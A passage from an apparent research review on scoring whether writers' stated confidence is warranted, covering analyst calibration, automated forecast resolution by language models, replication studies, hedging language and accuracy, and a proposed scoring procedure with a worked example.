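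The analysts did very well. Given a random pair of events, one that happened and one that didn't, there was a 94% chance that they had assigned the higher probability to the one that happened. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always stating the overall rate of occurrence. The typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency was about 13 percentage points, mostly because the analysts were underconfident, giving probabilities too close to 50%. They were more underconfident about hard questions and about questions that mattered more to policymakers, which Mandel and Barnes interpret as a professional norm of caution.

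To measure how much this caution cost, the researchers pushed every probability f away from 0.5 with the formula

fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ).

When the parameter *a* is set to 2.2, the adjustment changes a forecast of 0.75 to 0.92. It reduced the typical gap from 12.7 points to 4.2. The researchers chose 2.2 because it worked best on these same forecasts, so the improvement on new ones would probably be smaller. They advise other organisations to study their own record before copying the adjustment.

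These writers were careful, but bolder wording would have served their readers better. A scorer that penalises only overstatement, as RIGOURATE does, cannot detect such underconfidence. The result also seems to hold when forecasters use words instead of numbers. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up, translated verbal probabilities such as "likely" into numbers for 2,013 forecasts and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence.

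Mandel and Barnes tested whether leaving out the ambiguous outcomes had made the analysts look more accurate than they were. They coded those outcomes as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 and recalculated the average Brier score, which rose only to 0.090. But this test is lenient, because a forecast of 0.9 gets a penalty of only 0.16 if the outcome is coded 0.5, compared with 0.81 if the event clearly didn't happen.

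### Automatic resolution

People are too slow to resolve the claims in a training corpus. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) found in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that careful manual resolution took 13 minutes per question, even with AI help. At that rate, a million claims would take more than 200,000 hours.

A system built at the company FutureSearch uses language models that search the web. Given a news article or company report, the models propose questions about the future and specify exactly how each will be settled. Other models then discard questions that are ambiguous, uninteresting or hard to resolve. Of 14,073 draft questions, 1,499 remained after this screening and the removal of duplicates. A few months later, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 resolved any disagreements.

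An expert forecaster checked 100 of the answers by hand and found four errors. Two were plain mistakes. In the other two, the system answered a question it should have annulled because the required data never appeared. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. On their own, the Gemini copies would not have annulled any questions, because they tended to accept search snippets at face value. Accepting snippets this way would do more harm on ordinary documents, where many claims are too vague to have an answer.

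Even a small error rate in the verdicts distorts measured calibration. If 5% of verdicts are wrong, a writer whose claims made with 90% confidence come true 90% of the time will appear to be right only 86% of the time. A scorer can correct for this as Lehner and colleagues did, if someone has measured the error rate on claims of the same kind.

Bosse and colleagues wrote their questions to be resolvable, but no published system appears to have measured its accuracy at extracting and resolving predictions that authors made in their own words. The closest attempt is an informal one by Karpathy (2025), *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*. It used GPT-5.1 to review 930 discussions from December 2015 on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The model described what had happened since and graded the commenters. The run cost about $58 and took around an hour,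 so expense is no longer much of an obstacle, but Karpathy reports no check of whether the grades were right.

### Replication as resolution

Scientific papers seldom predict a dated event, so the nearest thing to a resolution is a replication, in which other researchers test the same claim with new data. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the largest recent effort through its SCORE programme (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence). Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, attempted to replicate 274 positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Most of the replications were large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect as big as the one originally reported.

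49.3% of the papers replicated by the most common criterion, a statistically significant result in the same pattern as the original. The rate was 55.1% for individual claims. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so a replication may support a claim that two things are related but not that they are closely related. A scorer should therefore judge the claim at the strength the author gave it.

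A replication study also has to choose what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. If every paper had expressed 0.80 confidence in its finding, that confidence would have been too high by 5 percentage points under the most lenient criterion and by 51 under the strictest. The most lenient criterion pools the new data with the original data, so the original result helps to confirm itself. The strictest requires the original effect to lie within the replication's margin of error, so a paper can fail because the effect turns out larger than reported as well as smaller.

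López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, simulated studies like those in SCORE and found that, at typical sample sizes, none of these criteria could reliably establish whether a single replication had succeeded. Recording each failed replication as a 0 would therefore add false certainty to the calibration score. It would be better to record the probability that the claim is true given both studies, such as 0.3.

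Reanalysing a study's original data takes less work than replicating the study, but it doesn't test whether the conclusion holds in new data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises another part of SCORE, in which independent analysts reworked the data from 100 papers and 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion. That is much higher than the replication rate, and the programme found that its measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another. A scorer that treated a successful reanalysis as proof would pass many claims that fail with new data.

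### How many outcomes does a scorer need?

If a writer's claims are independent and each has probability p of being true, the share that prove true among n of them has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For well-calibrated claims made at 80% confidence, the share that proves true among 25 outcomes has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/25), or 8 percentage points. A 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, so shrinking the margin to 2 points takes 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2/0.02², or about 1,540 outcomes.

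| Resolved claims at 80% | Standard error | 95% margin | Where a scorer might find that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 13 points | 25 points | One long document |
| **25** | 8 points | 16 points | An author who makes many predictions |
| **246** | 2.6 points | 5 points | A large site |
| **1,540** | 1 point | 2 points | A genre, such as market commentary |

These figures are the number of outcomes needed at one level of confidence, so a writer who uses five levels needs five times as many. Mandel and Barnes collected 1,514 usable forecasts from six years of work by 15 analysts. That is roughly enough for a 2-point margin at one level, but the forecasts were spread across all nine levels of their scale.

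Real claims are also less informative than the formula assumes, because claims in the same document tend to be right or wrong together. A page with twenty predictions about an election may get most of them wrong if the wrong party wins. Suppose the 1,540 claims come from 77 pages with 20 claims each, and outcomes on the same page have a correlation of 0.1. The claims then give about as much information as 530 independent claims, and the margin of error grows from 2 to 3.4 percentage points.

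Outcomes therefore reveal almost nothing about the calibration of a single document. An author's record can reveal gross errors, such as claims made at 80% that come true half the time, and may also help in judging her other work. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) describes a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years, and forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over time. The forecasts were all about world politics, though, so this doesn't show that someone with a good record on elections will be reliable about medicine.

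Rankings of authors need particular care because the top places go to people who were lucky as well as good. Karpathy's *Hall of Fame* ranks Hacker News commenters by average grade, and the top commenter has 25 grades. Letter grades aren't probabilities, so the table doesn't apply to them directly, but 25 is still a small number of grades for singling out one person from a large forum.

Outcomes can show what probability a site's or genre's wording corresponds to. A scorer might learn that events called "probable" happen 55% of the time when market commentators use the word and 85% of the time when intelligence analysts do. But it can't apply that average to every document, because it would misjudge a writer whose evidence is better than usual, just as it would if it relied on base rates.

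### Claims that never resolve

Claims that later events can settle differ from the rest. Mandel and Barnes did not score the quarter of the Canadian analysts' judgments that were explanations, such as why a government had acted as it did, or the 15% that were conditional forecasts. Most web pages probably explain more than they predict, so a good score on forecasts would cover only a small part of their content. In SCORE, the researchers began with 3,900 papers, selected 1,500 as eligible for replication, started replicating 198 and finished 164. Psychology made up 24% of the initial papers and 35% of those finished, partly because selection depended on which studies the available researchers could repeat.

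Dropping vague claims also lets writers protect their scores by being vague. A sentence like "the city will face growing pressure over its pipes" can hardly be wrong, and if the scorer ignores it, it doesn't hurt the writer's score. The scorer can at least report how much the unresolved claims could change the result. Suppose a writer makes 100 claims at 80% confidence, 80 of them resolve, and 64 of those are true. Her resolved claims match her stated confidence exactly, but the true share among all 100 could be anywhere from 64% to 84%. For the 237 events that Lehner and colleagues extracted, the same calculation gives a range from 49% to 70%.

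Forecasts about the near future resolve first, which also distorts the scores. In an article from 2018, a forecast about 2019 has resolved, but one about 2040 has not. If writers are more overconfident about the distant future, scoring them only on resolved forecasts will rate them too favourably for decades.

### Outcome bias and hindsight

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this outcome bias in 1988. They described medical decisions and gambles to students, who rated the thinking behind the same decision as better when the result was good. A scorer that rewards documents for being right has the same bias and favors lucky writers.

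Karpathy prompted the model to grade people "considering what happened", so it could give a high grade to a commenter who guessed well but offered no reasons. That suits his purpose of finding prescient comments, but a scorer of warranted confidence has to judge whether the confidence was warranted separately from whether the claim proved right.

Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, argue that experts who review their work by criticising the reasoning, without checking outcomes, often draw lessons that are measurably wrong. If reviewers and writers share a mistaken idea of what counts as good evidence, only outcomes will expose the mistake.

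Hindsight can also distort the reading of the text. Readers who know how things turned out may remember "a fair chance" as a strong prediction if the event happened and a weak one if it didn't, which makes the writer look better than she was. Lehner and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing Stratfor forecasts that people read years later with three that they read at the start of the forecast period. The gap between the probabilities inferred for true and false events was 0.15 for the forecasts read years later and 0.37 for those read at the start, whereas hindsight would have made the gap larger for the forecasts read later.

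But the two groups contained different documents. One of the three early readings covered Sudan in 2011. The 14 events in it that never happened had an average inferred probability of only 0.075, which alone would make the separation look good. In a stronger test, informed and uninformed readers would interpret the same documents. Lehner and colleagues recommend including readers who know little about the subject.

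A language model is an extreme case of an informed reader because its training data may describe the outcome of nearly every event in an old document. This is harmless when the model's task is to find the outcome, but it can bias the earlier steps, where the model might pick out predictions that later became famous or overrate the confidence of those that came true. One safeguard is to replace the names and events with neutral ones before a model rates the wording. Another is to extract the predictions with a model whose training data ended before the events, although few suitable models exist for documents from 2015.

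### Forecasts in place of outcomes

A forecasting system given only the information available when the author wrote could supply q directly. The scorer wouldn't have to wait for the question to resolve, and a lucky guess would get no credit, because the system's probability would reflect the evidence at the time.

Scoring documents against a forecaster's probabilities instead of actual outcomes could also require far fewer claims. Suppose the evidence supports 0.80 for each of a set of claims, and one writer says 0.80 while another says 0.90. The first writer's Brier score is better by only 0.01 on average, while the difference on a single claim has a standard deviation of 0.08. It therefore takes about 250 outcomes for the advantage to reach twice its standard error. If a forecaster's probabilities replace the outcomes, and their errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.10, about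 16 claims are enough. But collecting more claims can't correct a systematic error in those probabilities, a bias that real outcomes don't have.

Bosse and colleagues tested how well such systems forecast. They collected and saved web research on their questions in October 2025, then had models forecast from it, so later models couldn't gain newer information by searching. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. About 29% of the questions resolved positively, so always answering 0.29 would have scored about 0.21. These models clearly have some skill, and newer ones may have more. But a Brier score combines a forecaster's error with the unpredictability of the events, so we can't tell from Gemini 3 Pro's 0.134 how far its probabilities were from those the evidence supported.

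Skill on news questions may also not extend to research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), GPT-4.1 correctly judged how AI research ideas had turned out only 51.9% of the time. Fine-tuning it on the results of earlier ideas raised this to 77.0% on later ones. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its training data ran too late for a fair test. In SCORE, two methods of collecting human predictions about replication reached 76% and 78% accuracy, but none of three automated methods was consistently effective. Some of these predate today's language models, so the result is a reason to test a forecaster in each field before relying on it there.

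A forecaster can help only with documents whose outcomes are hidden from it. A current model's training data probably includes what happened after a page from 2015 was written. It can't include the outcomes for a page from last month, but those aren't known yet, so nobody can check the model's forecast. Outcomes are therefore most useful for old documents and forecasts for new ones, but a scorer that relied on both would have to assume that a forecaster's past accuracy carries over to claims that haven't resolved.

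The pages a forecaster reads can also mislead it. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested four models on questions from prediction markets. Adding a single invented news article flipped the models' decisions in 51.6% of cases, compared with 17.4% in a control with fresh news. When asked to identify fabricated articles, the models flagged at least 92% of the fakes but also 46% of the genuine passages. A corpus scorer faces the same danger whenever it searches old web pages for evidence, and the search results may include the document it is scoring. The scorer's designers should exclude that document and any copies, then check how much the forecast changes when they remove each remaining source in turn.

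## Does the style of writing show whether confidence is earned?

A document's style could help a scorer judge its confidence when the outcomes of its claims are unknown, as they usually are. If reliable and unreliable writers word their claims differently, the scorer could learn the difference from writers with known records, then apply it to everyone else. Researchers have looked for such differences mainly among forecasters and scientists, because other people have already checked many of their claims. They have found some, but accurate writers hedge more than inaccurate ones in some kinds of text and less in others.

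### Forecasters on Good Judgment Open

In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied Good Judgment Open, a website where people forecast world events. For a question such as whether Kim Jong Un will visit Seoul before a certain date, a user gives a probability and can add a written justification. The researchers used 441 yes-or-no questions with known answers and excluded very short justifications, text that wasn't in English, posts that were mostly quotation, and users with fewer than five forecasts with justifications. This left 55,099 forecasts by 2,284 people.

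Users choose their own questions, so someone could get a good Brier score by picking easy ones. To adjust for this, the researchers calculated how many standard deviations each score was from the average for that question. They then averaged each person's results and compared the 500 best forecasters with the 500 worst.

A program that detects hedges classed a larger share of the top 500 forecasters' sentences as uncertain, and these forecasters also used more words from a standard list of tentative terms. Chance would produce differences like these less than once in a thousand tries, but the main comparison gives only significance levels, not the size of the differences. Phrases such as "it seems unlikely" and "it is likely" were among the strongest signs of a good forecaster, while "it will be" and "there will be" were among the strongest signs of a poor one.

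Besides hedging differently, the top forecasters wrote longer justifications (69 words and punctuation marks on average, against 47), quoted outside sources more often, used more numbers, wrote more about the past and showed less emotion. A model that used all of the text could tell the top 500 from the bottom 500 about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Zong and colleagues then tried to identify good forecasters from their first justification alone. They trained three models on some of the forecasters and used the models to rank about 450 others. For comparison, they ranked the same people by the score of their first forecast, which requires knowing how the event turned out. The table shows what share of the highest-ranked people belonged to the better half of all forecasters.

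| Ranking method | Top 10 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score of the first forecast** | 60% | 64% | 62% |
| **Model based on words and short phrases** | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| **Convolutional neural network** | 90% | 68% | 64% |
| **BERT, a pretrained language model** | 80% | 70% | 67% |

The text did about as well as the outcome, or slightly better. The outcome is a weak benchmark, because a single outcome reveals little about a person's skill. The differences in the last column are also small enough to be chance, since a share near 65% among 100 people has a standard error of about five percentage points. Still, a scorer could use the text immediately instead of waiting for the event.

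### Analysts' earnings notes

Zong and colleagues also tested whether wording differs between one person's better and worse forecasts, using 16,044 notes by financial analysts at the research firm CFRA. Each note forecast a company's earnings per share. The error was the gap between forecast and actual earnings, divided by the actual earnings. The researchers standardised the errors within each analyst, so a note counted as accurate if its error was small for that analyst.

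The 4,000 most accurate notes contained fewer uncertain statements than the 4,000 least accurate ones, the opposite of the result on the forum.

Part of the difference may come from which companies the notes covered. When a company roughly breaks even, the forecast error divided by its earnings is enormous. One analyst forecast $1.63 a share for a company that lost one cent, an error of 164 times the actual figure. Analysts probably hedge more about companies in trouble, so the less accurate notes may be more hedged because they cover companies that are hard to forecast. The hedging would still help a scorer judge whether confidence is warranted, since a writer who recognises a hard case ought to hedge more.

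### Overall hedging and hedging that varies with accuracy

Zong and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two results. Skilled writers may hedge more overall, while each writer hedges least on the claims that turn out to be right.

| | Hedged claims | Flat claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Careful writer** | 60 of 80 true (75%) | 19 of 20 true (95%) | 79% true |
| **Bold writer** | 9 of 20 true (45%) | 44 of 80 true (55%) | 53% true |
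| **Both together** | 69 of 100 true (69%) | 63 of 100 true (63%) | 66% true |

Each writer's flat claims are true more often than their hedged ones. But when we pool the claims, the hedged ones are true more often, because most of them come from the careful writer. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

The covariance between stating a claim flatly and being right has one part within writers and another between them. The within-writer part averages +0.024. The between-writer part is −0.039, because the writer who makes more flat claims is right less often. They add up to −0.015 for the pooled claims, so a scorer trained on pooled claims would reward hedging, while one trained on a single writer's claims would reward flat statements.

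The example also shows why a scorer should compare a sentence with the writer's habits. A flat statement that a water filter lowers lead has a 95% chance of being true if it comes from the careful writer and a 55% chance if it comes from the bold one.

But variation in hedging isn't enough to show that a writer knows which claims are weak. A third writer might also be right 79% of the time but hedge four claims in five at random. She would hedge as often as the careful writer, but her unhedged claims would be true only 79% of the time. Without knowing which claims are true, a scorer can still check whether the hedges fall on the claims with the weakest evidence. It should compare claims of the same kind, or it may only detect that a writer hedges more about nutrition than about chemistry.

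There is little evidence that real writers follow this pattern. Zong and colleagues checked whether analysts who hedged more overall made smaller errors on average, and found a correlation of −0.24 between hedging and error, which fits the pattern. But with only 19 analysts, the 95% interval runs from about −0.63 to +0.25, so the true relationship could be strong, absent or mildly reversed. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is very small and that they did not adjust for some analysts covering harder companies. The forum users and analysts also differed in profession, subject and type of forecast, any of which could explain the reversal. A better test would compare different writers, and each writer's own claims, within one set of documents, but no published study appears to have done this.

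### Tests on other forecasters

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, tested the forum result on two tournaments funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Among 485 paid online workers in 2019, those who used more tentative words were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.17. In an earlier four-season tournament, the correlation was only 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Comparing the question with similar past events predicted accuracy better in both tournaments (correlations of 0.18 and 0.32), as did weighing conflicting arguments (0.20 and 0.28).

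As an experiment, the organisers of the earlier tournament gave randomly chosen forecasters a short course in judging probabilities. The trained forecasters were more accurate, but after allowing for length, they used about 0.4 fewer tentative words per hundred, from a starting level of a little over five. "Superforecasters", the top performers from earlier seasons, also used slightly fewer tentative words than untrained people working alone. People can therefore become more accurate while hedging less. But these forecasters also gave a numerical probability, so they had less need to express doubt in words than the writer of an ordinary document.

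*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, which used 55,463 written rationales from the same four-season tournament. GPT-4o rated each rationale for 60 patterns of reasoning, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), and a regression combined the ratings into a single score. On data not used to fit the regression, the score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts and at 0.51 with a forecaster's average accuracy over a season. The correlations for older methods of text analysis were 0.06 and 0.39.

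Confident language had no consistent relationship with accuracy. In the regression for individual forecasts, "extreme confidence", which covers statements that an event will or will not happen or is nearly certain, had the largest negative weight. But "inevitable or impossible", which sounds much the same, had the second-largest positive weight. The researchers had predicted no direction for this second pattern because such language can be either justified or overstated. For example, a forecaster has good reason to sound certain when writing that a parliament can't vote by Friday because it doesn't sit until Monday. Speculative words such as "could" and "might" also had no clear positive relationship with accuracy.

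The largest positive weight was on the match between a rationale's wording and the forecaster's stated probability. Few documents state probabilities, so a corpus scorer can seldom use this measure. GPT-4o was also given the probability when it rated each rationale, so the correlations may be higher than they would be from the text alone.

The correlations might also have arisen because GPT-4o's training data included the outcomes of these old events. To test this, the researchers applied the same regression to a new experiment whose questions resolved in 2025, after the model's training data ended. The correlations fell only slightly, to 0.16 for forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters.

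The score was much better at finding weak forecasts than at picking out the best. When the researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score, accuracy rose steeply across the lowest three groups and hardly at all across the other six. If this holds for other documents, writing style would be more useful for removing the worst pages than for ranking the rest. The method costs about $0.007 per rationale, and the rationales average 60 words. Rating 500 million documents of that length would cost about $3.5 million, and longer documents would cost more.

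Human impressions of quality can be a poor guide too. In the same tournament, people rated 5,190 of the rationales for usefulness. Their ratings correlated at only 0.07 with forecast accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the score on the same rationales. The ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the word count, although length had almost no relationship with accuracy. Extreme confidence had the largest weight in predicting accuracy but almost none in predicting the ratings.

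The comparison is somewhat unfair to the raters, who did not see the probabilities and, unlike the regression, were not trained on outcomes. In the 2025 experiment, human ratings predicted the accuracy of individual forecasts slightly better than the score did (0.19 against 0.16), but length was again the strongest single predictor of the ratings. A scorer trained on people's impressions of quality may therefore learn to prefer long documents.

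### The language of studies that replicate

Research papers seem to show the opposite of the forum result. In *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024) collected 299 preregistered replications of studies in psychology and behavioural economics, of which 42% succeeded. They asked whether the wording of the original studies helped predict which ones would replicate, after accounting for other information about the studies.

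That other information included each study's topic, effect size, p-value, number of participants, citation count and authors' seniority, along with details of the replication. The researchers represented the text in two ways. One was a list of 100 numbers summarising the words used. The other combined counts of words from psychological dictionaries with measures of readability and narrative structure. They trained their models on a random 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing.

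| Text used | Other information only | Both, with all text measures | Test splits in which adding text helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Description of the study** | 0.696 | 0.725 | 70% |
| **Whole article** | 0.696 | 0.716 | 64% |
| **Abstract** | 0.675 | 0.666 | 44% |

Adding the study text improved the predictions modestly. Adding the abstract made them slightly worse, so style may help little when a corpus holds only abstracts. In a separate test, models trained on pre-2012 articles predicted results for later ones, and adding the study text raised the AUROC from 0.673 to 0.820. This suggests the pattern lasts over time, but the test set had only 63 studies.

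Herzenstein and colleagues describe the language of replicable studies as detailed, transparent and confident. Those studies contained more quantifiers, such as "each" and "more", and more words from a dictionary of terms that express certainty. Non-replicable studies contained more abstract and more positive language. The researchers suggest that authors have a sense of how solid their results are and reveal it, knowingly or not, in how they write.

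The evidence for detail is stronger than the evidence for confidence. The most common certainty words in these papers were "all", "positive", "completed", "total" and "accuracy". A sentence such as "all participants completed the task" contains two of them but expresses no confidence in a finding. The researchers treat the future tense as a sign of vagueness, but the dictionary for it counts "will" and "then" as well as "may" and "might". A scorer therefore shouldn't take these results as proof that boosters are a good sign. The researchers also tested about sixty features, so around three would have reached the usual 5% threshold by chance, and seven of the word-based measures in their tables reached it.

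The researchers also looked at six articles that each contained one study that replicated and one that didn't. This holds the authors and their general style constant, so it comes closer to the comparison a scorer needs. Of 62 features, 26 differed by at least 0.3 standard deviations between the paired studies. But with only six pairs, about half of all features would differ by that much even if wording had no relationship with replication. Twenty of the 26 differences were in the same direction as in the full data, which is only weak confirmation because the full data included the same six articles.

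In these pairs, the studies that replicated also tended to have larger effects and lower p-values, so their authors had good reason to write differently. This is how warranted confidence should work, but a scorer that can read the results may learn little more from the style.

If confident wording does go with replicable findings, the difference between comparing writers and comparing one writer's claims can't fully explain the reversal. Most of the 299 studies had different authors, as the forum posts did, yet the results were the opposite. The type of document may also matter, since "it seems unlikely" in a forum post may show that the writer considered both sides, while a similar phrase in a finished paper, after months of analysis, may show that the result was weak.

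### Genre, education and second languages

If the meaning of a hedge depends on the type of document, a scorer could do well just by recognising the type, as it could by recognising the topic. Developers should measure accuracy within each type and also test the scorer on a type it wasn't trained on. The regression in the 2026 work on rationales passed a mild version of the second test, since it worked on new questions and new people. But the training and test texts were both explanations of forecasts, and the researchers say it is an open question whether the method works outside forecasting.

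Education creates a similar problem. On Good Judgment Open, the better forecasters wrote longer sentences and used harder words. These habits may reflect schooling as well as better judgment, and Zong and colleagues had no information about users' backgrounds to separate the two. A scorer that learned the forum's pattern might mark down a mechanic who writes short, plain sentences about gearboxes, even if they are all correct.

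Writers working in a second language could lose marks for similar reasons. They may know "maybe" but not "it seems unlikely", which leaves them fewer ways to express exactly how doubtful they are. If they learned to write in a culture that hedges less, they may also sound more confident than they intend. None of these studies appears to report results for second-language writers separately. Zong and colleagues did not test their models for differences between demographic groups, and they warn against using the models for decisions that could affect someone's career.

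Comparing each claim with the writer's other claims would remove some of this unfairness, because it accounts for the writer's usual style. It would not help a writer who has only a few hedging phrases to cover every degree of doubt. It also requires enough text by one author to establish that style, and many web pages have no named author.

### Imitation of style

A reliable sign of good judgment can stop working once people have a reason to copy it. Suppose 60% of reliable writers use a certain careful style, but only 30% of unreliable ones do. If the two groups are equally common, a page in that style has a 67% chance of coming from a reliable writer. If half of the unreliable writers who don't use the style then adopt it, 65% of the unreliable group will use it, and the chance falls to 48%, slightly below the 50% chance for a page whose style is unknown.

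The four-season tournament offers some evidence that grading people on their explanations can change the explanations without a matching improvement in accuracy. In the last season, the organisers told some forecasters that they would grade them on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines. According to the 2022 analysis by Karvetski and colleagues, this grading added about 21 words to each rationale, compared with 16 for the training. It increased the use of comparisons with past events by about as much as the training did, but improved accuracy by less than half as much.

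Herzenstein and colleagues warn that the language of replicable studies may change as their findings spread, and recommend recalibrating the model when new replications appear. For a corpus scorer, machine-written text is the greater danger. A language model can easily add "it seems unlikely" or a paragraph of counterarguments to any page, and a developer who generates text to pass a filter has a direct reason to add them. Most of the writing in these studies predates the widespread use of such models, so its patterns may not hold for the newest pages in a corpus.

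Hedging that varies with accuracy is harder to fake than an overall level of hedging. A writer can sound careful by putting "may" in every second sentence, but to put it in the right sentences she has to know which claims are weak. A language model that did this consistently would show knowledge of the subject. The scorer still needs outcomes, or a separate judgment of the evidence for each claim, to tell such a writer or model from one that places hedges at random.

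## How could a corpus scorer combine these signals, and what would a model learn from the result?

A scorer could combine three of these signals: the strength of the evidence, the base rate for the kind of claim, and a separate measurement of how confident the wording is. Too few outcomes are known to score individual documents, but the known ones can be used to test the scorer. The procedure below is a proposal. Published work covers most of its parts, but nobody appears to have built the whole system.

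### A proposed procedure

1. **Extract the claims.** A language model lists the document's factual claims, merges sentences about the same claim and gives each claim a weight for its importance. It keeps conclusions and forecasts, which automated fact-checkers tend to drop, and leaves out value judgements.
2. **Strip the confidence wording.** A second model rewrites each claim and its evidence in neutral language, so that the wording can't sway the judge. The word list of van Nuenen and Sachdeva can flag likely hedges and boosters, but the model still has to decide which of them are part of the claim.
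3. **Estimate a range for q.** The scorer starts from the range of base rates for that kind of claim. A judge then rates how far the evidence should raise or lower the odds, using only what was available when the author wrote.
4. **Measure the expressed confidence, c.** Another model reads the original wording, perhaps with the help of a lexicon like that of Yeh and colleagues, which runs from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt".
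5. **Score only gaps outside the range.** If the range runs from l to u, the gap is c − u when c is above u, c − l when c is below l, and 0 otherwise. As before, a positive gap means overstatement.
6. **Allow "cannot judge".** The scorer gives this result when the range is wider than some limit, such as 0.5, and leaves the claim out of the document's score.

At step 3, the judge should consider agreement among sources, counting independent sources and ignoring copies. The score should exclude style, because the same style can mean different things in different kinds of documents.

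Using a range for q protects writers from some of the scorer's ignorance. A single estimate ranked the engineer with unpublished test records below an uninformed writer, but with a range from 0.3 to 0.9, neither has a gap. The coin-tosser has no gap either, though, and with a range from 0 to 1, nobody would. Designers therefore have to justify the width of the ranges as well as their position.

### One page worked through

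Suppose that this invented page dates from March 2025:

> Lead is poisonous. Researchers followed 900 families for five years and found fewer reading problems among children whose homes had water filters, which clearly proves that filters protect children's reading. Our city has replaced 90% of its lead pipes since 2019 and has already paid for the rest, so it might finish by 2035. My own tap water tasted of metal last week.

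All the numbers below are invented too, including the base rates, which nobody has measured for web text.

| Claim | Base rate | Evidence multiplies the odds by | Range for q | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead is poisonous** (settled fact) | 0.90–0.98 | 2–10 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95 | Fits |
| **Filters protect children's reading** (one cohort study) | 0.30–0.50 | 0.7–2 | 0.23–0.67 | 0.97 | Too strong by 0.30 |
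| **The city will finish by 2035** (forecast) | 0.40–0.60 | 6–20 | 0.80–0.97 | 0.45 | Too weak by 0.35 |
| **The water tasted of metal** (first-hand report) | 0.40–0.98 | 1 | 0.40–0.98 | 0.95 | Cannot judge |

For the cohort study, the low base rate of 0.30 means odds of 0.43, which a multiplier of 0.7 reduces to 0.30, or a probability of 0.23. The high base rate of 0.50 means odds of 1, which a multiplier of 2 raises to 2, or a probability of 0.67. The multipliers are small because the base rate is for causal claims that already have one favourable study behind them, so they only adjust for how this study compares with a typical one. Counting the whole result again would use the same evidence twice. The upper multiplier is 2 because five years is a long follow-up. The lower one is 0.7 because families who buy filters may be richer and read to their children more, and the page doesn't mention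 any adjustment for this.

The page gives no evidence that lead is poisonous, but the scorer can find that evidence in reference works. The forecast has good evidence on the page, so the writer could have said more than "might". The first-hand report could come from an honest resident or from an advertisement with an invented customer, and the scorer can't tell which from the page.

Suppose the claim about reading is the page's main point and has a weight of 3, while the other claims each have a weight of 1. The scorer can judge claims with a total weight of 5 out of 6. Across the document, overstatement averages 3 × 0.30/5 = 0.18, and understatement averages 0.35/5 = 0.07. The scorer should report the two separately, because in a signed average of 0.11 the understated forecast would offset part of the overstated causal claim.

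If the writer replaced "clearly proves" with "may mean", c might fall to 0.50 and the overstatement would disappear. The same would happen at any value from 0.23 to 0.67, so the procedure finds large errors but can't reward a writer for choosing well between "possibly" and "more likely than not".

The scorer should also treat "cannot judge" as missing information rather than as a bad score. If a page contains too little for the scorer to judge, the page should keep the place it would have had without the score.

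### Checking with edited pairs

RIGOURATE's rewording test changed the claim and kept the evidence fixed. A fuller test would also change the evidence and keep the claim fixed, which takes four versions of each passage, pairing two wordings with two sets of evidence. Suppose that evidence from twelve homes warrants confidence between 0.20 and 0.60, that a trial in four thousand warrants between 0.85 and 0.98, and that "may lower" expresses 0.45 and "clearly lowers" 0.97.

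| Evidence | Size of gap for "may lower" | Size of gap for "clearly lowers" |
|---|---|---|
| **Twelve homes** | 0 | 0.37 |
| **Four thousand homes** | 0.40 | 0 |

Wording the claim more confidently raises the penalty by 0.37 when the evidence is weak and lowers it by 0.40 when the evidence is strong. The difference between these two changes, 0.77, measures whether the scorer compares wording with evidence. A scorer that just added a mark for hedging to a mark for strong evidence would get a difference of zero, whatever the size of the marks.

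The same passages can also reveal mistakes in each step. Changing only the wording should not change the range for q, and changing only the evidence should not change c. The first test also checks the blinding.

Trivial scorers give a baseline. One that always prefers the more hedged version is right for twelve homes and wrong for four thousand, so it scores 50% on a balanced set of pairs. One that always prefers the bolder version also scores 50%. But if writers overstate in 80% of the test cases, as they easily might in a set collected from press releases, the scorer that always prefers hedging will be right 80% of the time without using any evidence. Developers should therefore balance the set or report both trivial scores beside their own. The hedge detector that Madras and colleagues use would make a third baseline, and scorers based only on length or topic are worth testing too.

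### Checking with outcomes and people

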